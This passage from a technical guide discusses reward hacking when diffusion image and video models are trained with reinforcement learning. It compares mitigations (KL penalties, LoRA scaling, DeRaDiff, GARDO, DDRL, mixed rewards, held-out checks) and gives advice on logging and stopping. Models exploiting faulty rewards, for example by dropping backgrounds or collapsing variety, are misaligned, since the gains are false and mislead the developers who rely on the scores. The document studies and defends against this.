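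Two comparisons at nearly equal reward suggest that the penalty can help a good deal. He and colleagues also trained with DiffusionNFT. A run without the penalty scored 0.94 on GenEval after 400 steps, and a run with it scored 0.90 after 1,200. The run with the penalty scored higher on both HPSv3 (10.04 against 5.66) and ImageReward (0.89 against 0.62). In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model to render text. Flow-GRPO with the penalty reached an accuracy of 0.845, and DanceGRPO without it reached 0.846. Human voters preferred a third model to both, by 22 percentage points over Flow-GRPO and by 53 over DanceGRPO. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap.

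However, the penalised DiffusionNFT run still got worse between steps 400 and 1,200, with HPSv3 falling from 11.51 to 10.04 and ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89 while GenEval rose from 0.72 to 0.90. The penalty seems to slow hacking and often make it milder at a given reward, but not to stop it. Liang and colleagues are right that a penalty can't correct errors in a reward, though their claim about equal rewards looks too strong as a general rule.

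### Scaling back a finished model

Scaling LoRA weights needs no further training. The user multiplies the LoRA term in each layer by a number $\alpha$:

$$h = W_0x + \alpha\,BAx$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the pretrained model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the trained one. Clark and colleagues found that the images changed smoothly between the two. A developer can therefore train too far on purpose, compare the results at several values of $\alpha$, and keep the best.

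*DeRaDiff* mixes the outputs of the two models instead of their weights. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, start from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If the trained model has reached it for a penalty weight $\beta$, then

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\left(p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}\right)^{\lambda} = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)/\beta}$$

which, apart from scaling, is the optimum for a penalty weight of $\beta/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0.25$ should therefore imitate a model trained with a penalty four times as strong. Nobody can compute this mixture for finished pictures, so the method applies it at each denoising step. When both models use the same noise, the new mean is just a weighted average:

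$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,\mu_{\text{trained}}$$

Mixing at each step only approximates the mixture of finished pictures. If the LoRA weights change the network only slightly, its output is roughly linear in $\alpha$, so scaling the LoRA weights by $\alpha$ gives nearly the same result as DeRaDiff with $\lambda = \alpha$. DeRaDiff needs two models at generation time instead of one, but it also works when training has changed all the weights.

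Manujith and colleagues aligned SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, at six penalty strengths ($\beta$) and compared the real models with their imitations. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the average errors in CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore were all below 0.5% of the mean score. These small errors are weak evidence of precision because the real models' scores barely differed either. Between $\beta = 2{,}000$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$, the actual PickScore varied by only 0.0005, while the imitations were off by up to 0.0003. The images are perhaps better evidence, since a model that had hacked its reward at $\beta = 500$ produced images with $\lambda = 0.25$ whose style and detail resembled those of a model trained at $\beta = 2{,}000$.

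Aligning SDXL once took about 336 GPU hours. Imitating five penalty strengths from one trained model, instead of training five models, saves 80% of the training compute, but every picture then needs twice as many network evaluations. Values of $\lambda$ above 1 imitate a weaker penalty than the one used in training, and the pictures deteriorate if $\lambda$ is too large. The paper's example training method is a version of DPO for diffusion models, so it is less clear how well the approximation holds after DRaFT or Flow-GRPO.

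Scaling back can't fully restore variety after a collapse. Suppose the reference model draws two pictures equally often, and training raises the first one's probability to 99.9%. Mixing the two models with $\lambda = 0.5$ still gives the first picture 97% of the time, and $\lambda = 0.25$ gives it 85%. Mixing also undoes real improvements along with the hacked ones.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

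GARDO applies the KL penalty only to pictures whose reward looks untrustworthy. It scores each picture with the training reward and with two cheap auxiliary models, ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor. The scales differ, so the algorithm converts each score to a win rate $w$, the share of the batch that the picture beats. The uncertainty of a picture is

$$U = w(\text{training reward}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\text{aesthetic}) + w(\text{ImageReward})\big]$$

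A picture that scores higher than 90% of the batch on lettering but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.65. At the start of training, the algorithm penalises the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. It raises or lowers this share when the batch's average uncertainty moves outside its recent range.

The second change is a moving reference model. GARDO replaces the reference with the current model when the KL term passes a small threshold, or after 100 gradient steps if it hasn't. This stops the penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward, but also removes the fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original. If every round reached its optimum, $n$ rounds would give $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}$, as if the penalty weight were $\beta/n$. Real rounds stop well short of their optimum, but after many resets the penalty no longer measures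 the distance from the original model.

GARDO also multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in the group. It doesn't change the advantages of below-average pictures, so the model can't get a higher reward by drawing something strange. With average distances of around 0.2, the formula as printed shrinks the advantage of nearly every above-average picture, most of all the common ones, although He et al. describe it as amplifying rare good pictures.

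In the GenEval runs, GARDO matched the reward of training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. Its PickScore and HPSv3 scores were still slightly below those of the untrained model, and also below those of the run with an ordinary penalty. The paper also counts aesthetics and ImageReward as unseen measures, but GARDO uses those models to select which images to penalise, so the table above omits them. The diversity score has a similar weakness, because the same image network is used to compute distances in both training and testing.

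A fixed penalty can also hold back useful new abilities. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then tested them on drawing ten. The untrained model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a strong penalty, 27% with a weaker one and 28% with none. GARDO reached 38%. They tested GARDO only with sampled rewards, but GARDO's gate needs only scores for each picture, so it could also switch a penalty on and off in reward-gradient training.

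### Anchoring the model to data

Ye and colleagues think the usual KL penalty compares the trained model and the reference model on the wrong latents. It uses latents that the trained model produces, which drift away from the reference model's pretraining data. The reference model's predictions on these latents are unreliable, so agreement with them means little. In one run with a strong penalty, the measured KL divergence levelled off halfway through training, but the videos later developed unrealistic noise textures.

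Their method, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), compares the models on data instead. The ordinary KL penalty averages over the trained model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

DDRL uses the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which averages over real pictures or over pictures that the reference model generated in advance. Apart from a constant, this equals the ordinary denoising loss with suitable weights, so the algorithm never needs the reference model's predictions. Each update minimises

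$$\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,c,t) - \epsilon\|^2 \;-\; A\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

where $\tilde{x}_t$ is a data example with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $A$ is the advantage of a sampled picture divided by $\beta$.

Simply swapping one KL divergence for the other would change the optimum. Ye and colleagues therefore derive the method from a transformed reward, with $Z$ as a constant:

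$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[-e^{-(r-Z)/\beta}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_\theta$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}/p_\theta = e^{-(r-Z)/\beta}$, and so

$$p_\theta = p_{\text{data}}\,e^{(r-Z)/\beta}$$

which is the familiar optimum with the data in place of the reference model. The algorithm that they actually ran leaves out the transformation, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. Suppose the data contain two pictures equally often and their rewards differ by $3\beta$. The full objective would draw the better one 20 times as often. With the untransformed reward, the ratio is about 6. The practical version therefore follows high rewards more cautiously, which may account for some of its resistance to hacking.

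The main experiments used NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video models and about a million GPU hours. Fifteen researchers compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced each video. The table shows results for the smaller model after training on VideoAlign, which averages scores for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The vote is the percentage of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

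| Model | Text to video: vote | Text to video: reward | Image to video: vote | Image to video: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −22.9 | 0.408 | −4.2 | 0.079 |
| DanceGRPO | −10.5 | 0.715 | −6.4 | 0.254 |
| Flow-GRPO | −6.7 | 0.408 | −13.0 | 0.069 |
| DDRL | 0 | 0.604 | 0 | 0.177 |

DanceGRPO had the highest reward in both columns, but people preferred DDRL. DanceGRPO's scores for visual quality and motion rose, while its score for matching the prompt fell by 16% for text to video and 28% for image to video.

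These results also support early stopping. Voters preferred the untrained model to models trained for 256 rounds with either DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO. The models in the table were trained for only 128 rounds, and Ye and colleagues tested a running average of their weights. In seven of the eight combinations of model size, reward and task, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the untrained model did. This comparison is indirect, but it suggests that most of the shorter runs improved the videos.

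High-quality training data could explain part of DDRL's advantage on video. The text-rendering experiment avoids this problem because its data came from the untrained model. There, DDRL reached an accuracy of 0.823, slightly below the other methods, while its ImageReward and PickScore scores stayed at about the untrained model's level.

The data term is an ordinary denoising loss, so it works with both differentiable and non-differentiable rewards. *ImageReFL* combined it with reward gradients, and Zhang and colleagues combined it with sampled rewards in their policy-gradient runs.

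### Changing the reward

Training on several rewards at once makes it harder to exploit a fault in one of them. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the right objects against empty or simplified backgrounds. Adding HPSv2.1 brought back richer scenes. They say combining rewards delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, because the model can still come to rely on shortcuts if training goes on long enough.

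Combining rewards protects against hacking, but it can slow improvement on each one. Their model scored 0.976 on GenEval after training on that reward alone, and 0.924 after the same amount of training on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. GRPO's score fell further, from 0.962 to 0.771. Only a third of the prompts in the combined runs came from GenEval, so the drops aren't entirely due to conflict between the rewards. He et al. also found that lettering improved much more slowly when 20% of the reward came from aesthetics and ImageReward.

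Reward weights need more careful tuning in reward-gradient training, because the gradients of different rewards can differ greatly in size. Clark and colleagues tried several settings and chose weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score. They also trained separate LoRA weights for PickScore and HPSv2 and added them in varying proportions, which lets a user choose the balance between the two rewards after training.

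*Pref-GRPO* (2025), as He and colleagues describe it, uses a preference model to compare the pictures in a group in pairs, and each picture's reward is its win rate. This aims to stop GRPO from enlarging tiny differences between scores. However, a group of 24 pictures has 276 pairs, so the method needs many more evaluations than scoring each picture once. It also works only for preferences, not for rules such as an object count. If the preference model decides near-ties at random, the win rates are also noise.

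As a simpler remedy, He and colleagues suggest not dividing by the group's standard deviation. In their table, this raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so it isn't much protection by itself.

Rewards for single pictures can't detect that all the pictures look the same. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) belongs to a line of work that scores whole sets instead. For sampled-reward training, the difficulty is deciding which picture deserves the credit. One solution is to subtract the reward of the set without that picture:

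$$A_i = R(x_1,\dots,x_G) - R(\text{the same set without } x_i)$$

In a set of three white wolves and one grey one, let $R$ be the share of pairs that differ in colour. Three of the six pairs differ, so $R$ is 0.5. Without the grey wolf it would be 0, and without one of the white wolves it would be 0.67. Each wolf's advantage is $R$ for the full set minus $R$ without that wolf, which is 0.5 for the grey wolf and −0.17 for each white one. Reward-gradient training can use a set-level reward directly if the measure of difference is smooth.

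A model might also exploit a reward for variety by changing the background while drawing the same subject. Clark and colleagues tried adding a diversity term to their aesthetic training and using 95% dropout in the aesthetic predictor, but neither prevented the collapse. Changes that target a known fault have worked better, including flattening the reward, adding ArtifactReward, and subtracting the score for an unwanted description, as SRPO does.

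### Checking with other measures

A held-out reward is one that training never uses. It is most informative when it makes different mistakes from the training reward. Suppose the training reward is the sum of true quality, an error that it shares with the held-out reward, and an error of its own, while the held-out reward is the sum of quality, the shared error and another error. If all these parts are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, reweighting the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the averages as follows:

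| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Training reward | $3/\beta$ |
| Held-out reward | $2/\beta$ |
| True quality | $1/\beta$ |

Half of the improvement in the held-out score is false, and testing on more images would make the score more precise without removing this error. When a developer trains on PickScore and tests on HPSv2, the two models are likely to share errors because both build on CLIP.

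A metric can also fail to detect damage from reward hacking because it measures something else. In the GenEval runs without a penalty, ClipScore rose from 28.2 to 28.4 while HPSv3 fell by 31% and diversity by 29%. Diversity scores can be misleading too, because random noise or broken objects can raise them.

Human comparisons are the best check on all of these, but small tests are often inconclusive. If people prefer the trained model in 55% of comparisons, the test needs about 400 comparisons for the result to be two standard errors from an even split. Raters should see images for ordinary prompts as well as training prompts, without knowing which model made each image.

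### What to log and when to stop

A developer can record most of the warning signs automatically during training:

- **Rewards.** Log each reward separately, with its average and its spread. Ye and colleagues name a steep rise in the reward and a sharp fall in the standard deviation as possible signs of hacking. A falling component can hide inside a rising average, as DanceGRPO's match to the prompt did.
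- **Denoising loss.** Measure it on the same real or pretrained-model pictures throughout. Ye and colleagues found that most outputs were hacked once this loss had risen by more than 10%. Other models may need a different threshold.
- **Distance from the original model.** Keep measuring this even if the training algorithm moves its reference. A sudden rise is a reason to look at the pictures, but a steady value doesn't prove that they are sound.
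- **Held-out scores and diversity.** Use preference models built on different networks, and include a measure of something the training reward ignores.
- **Sample pictures.** Generate them from the same prompts and starting noise at every checkpoint, so that drifts in style or missing backgrounds are easy to spot.

Training should pause when held-out preference scores or diversity keep falling while the training reward rises. Under this rule, a developer would have gone back to a checkpoint near step 200 in the CLIP run by Ba and colleagues. The right stopping step differs between methods and rewards, so regular checkpoints matter more than a planned stopping point.

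The developer can then run blind human comparisons between the last few checkpoints and the model from before reward training. If the model uses LoRA, it makes sense to include a later checkpoint with its LoRA weights scaled down, since this needs no further training. The developer should release the one people prefer, even if its measured reward is lower.
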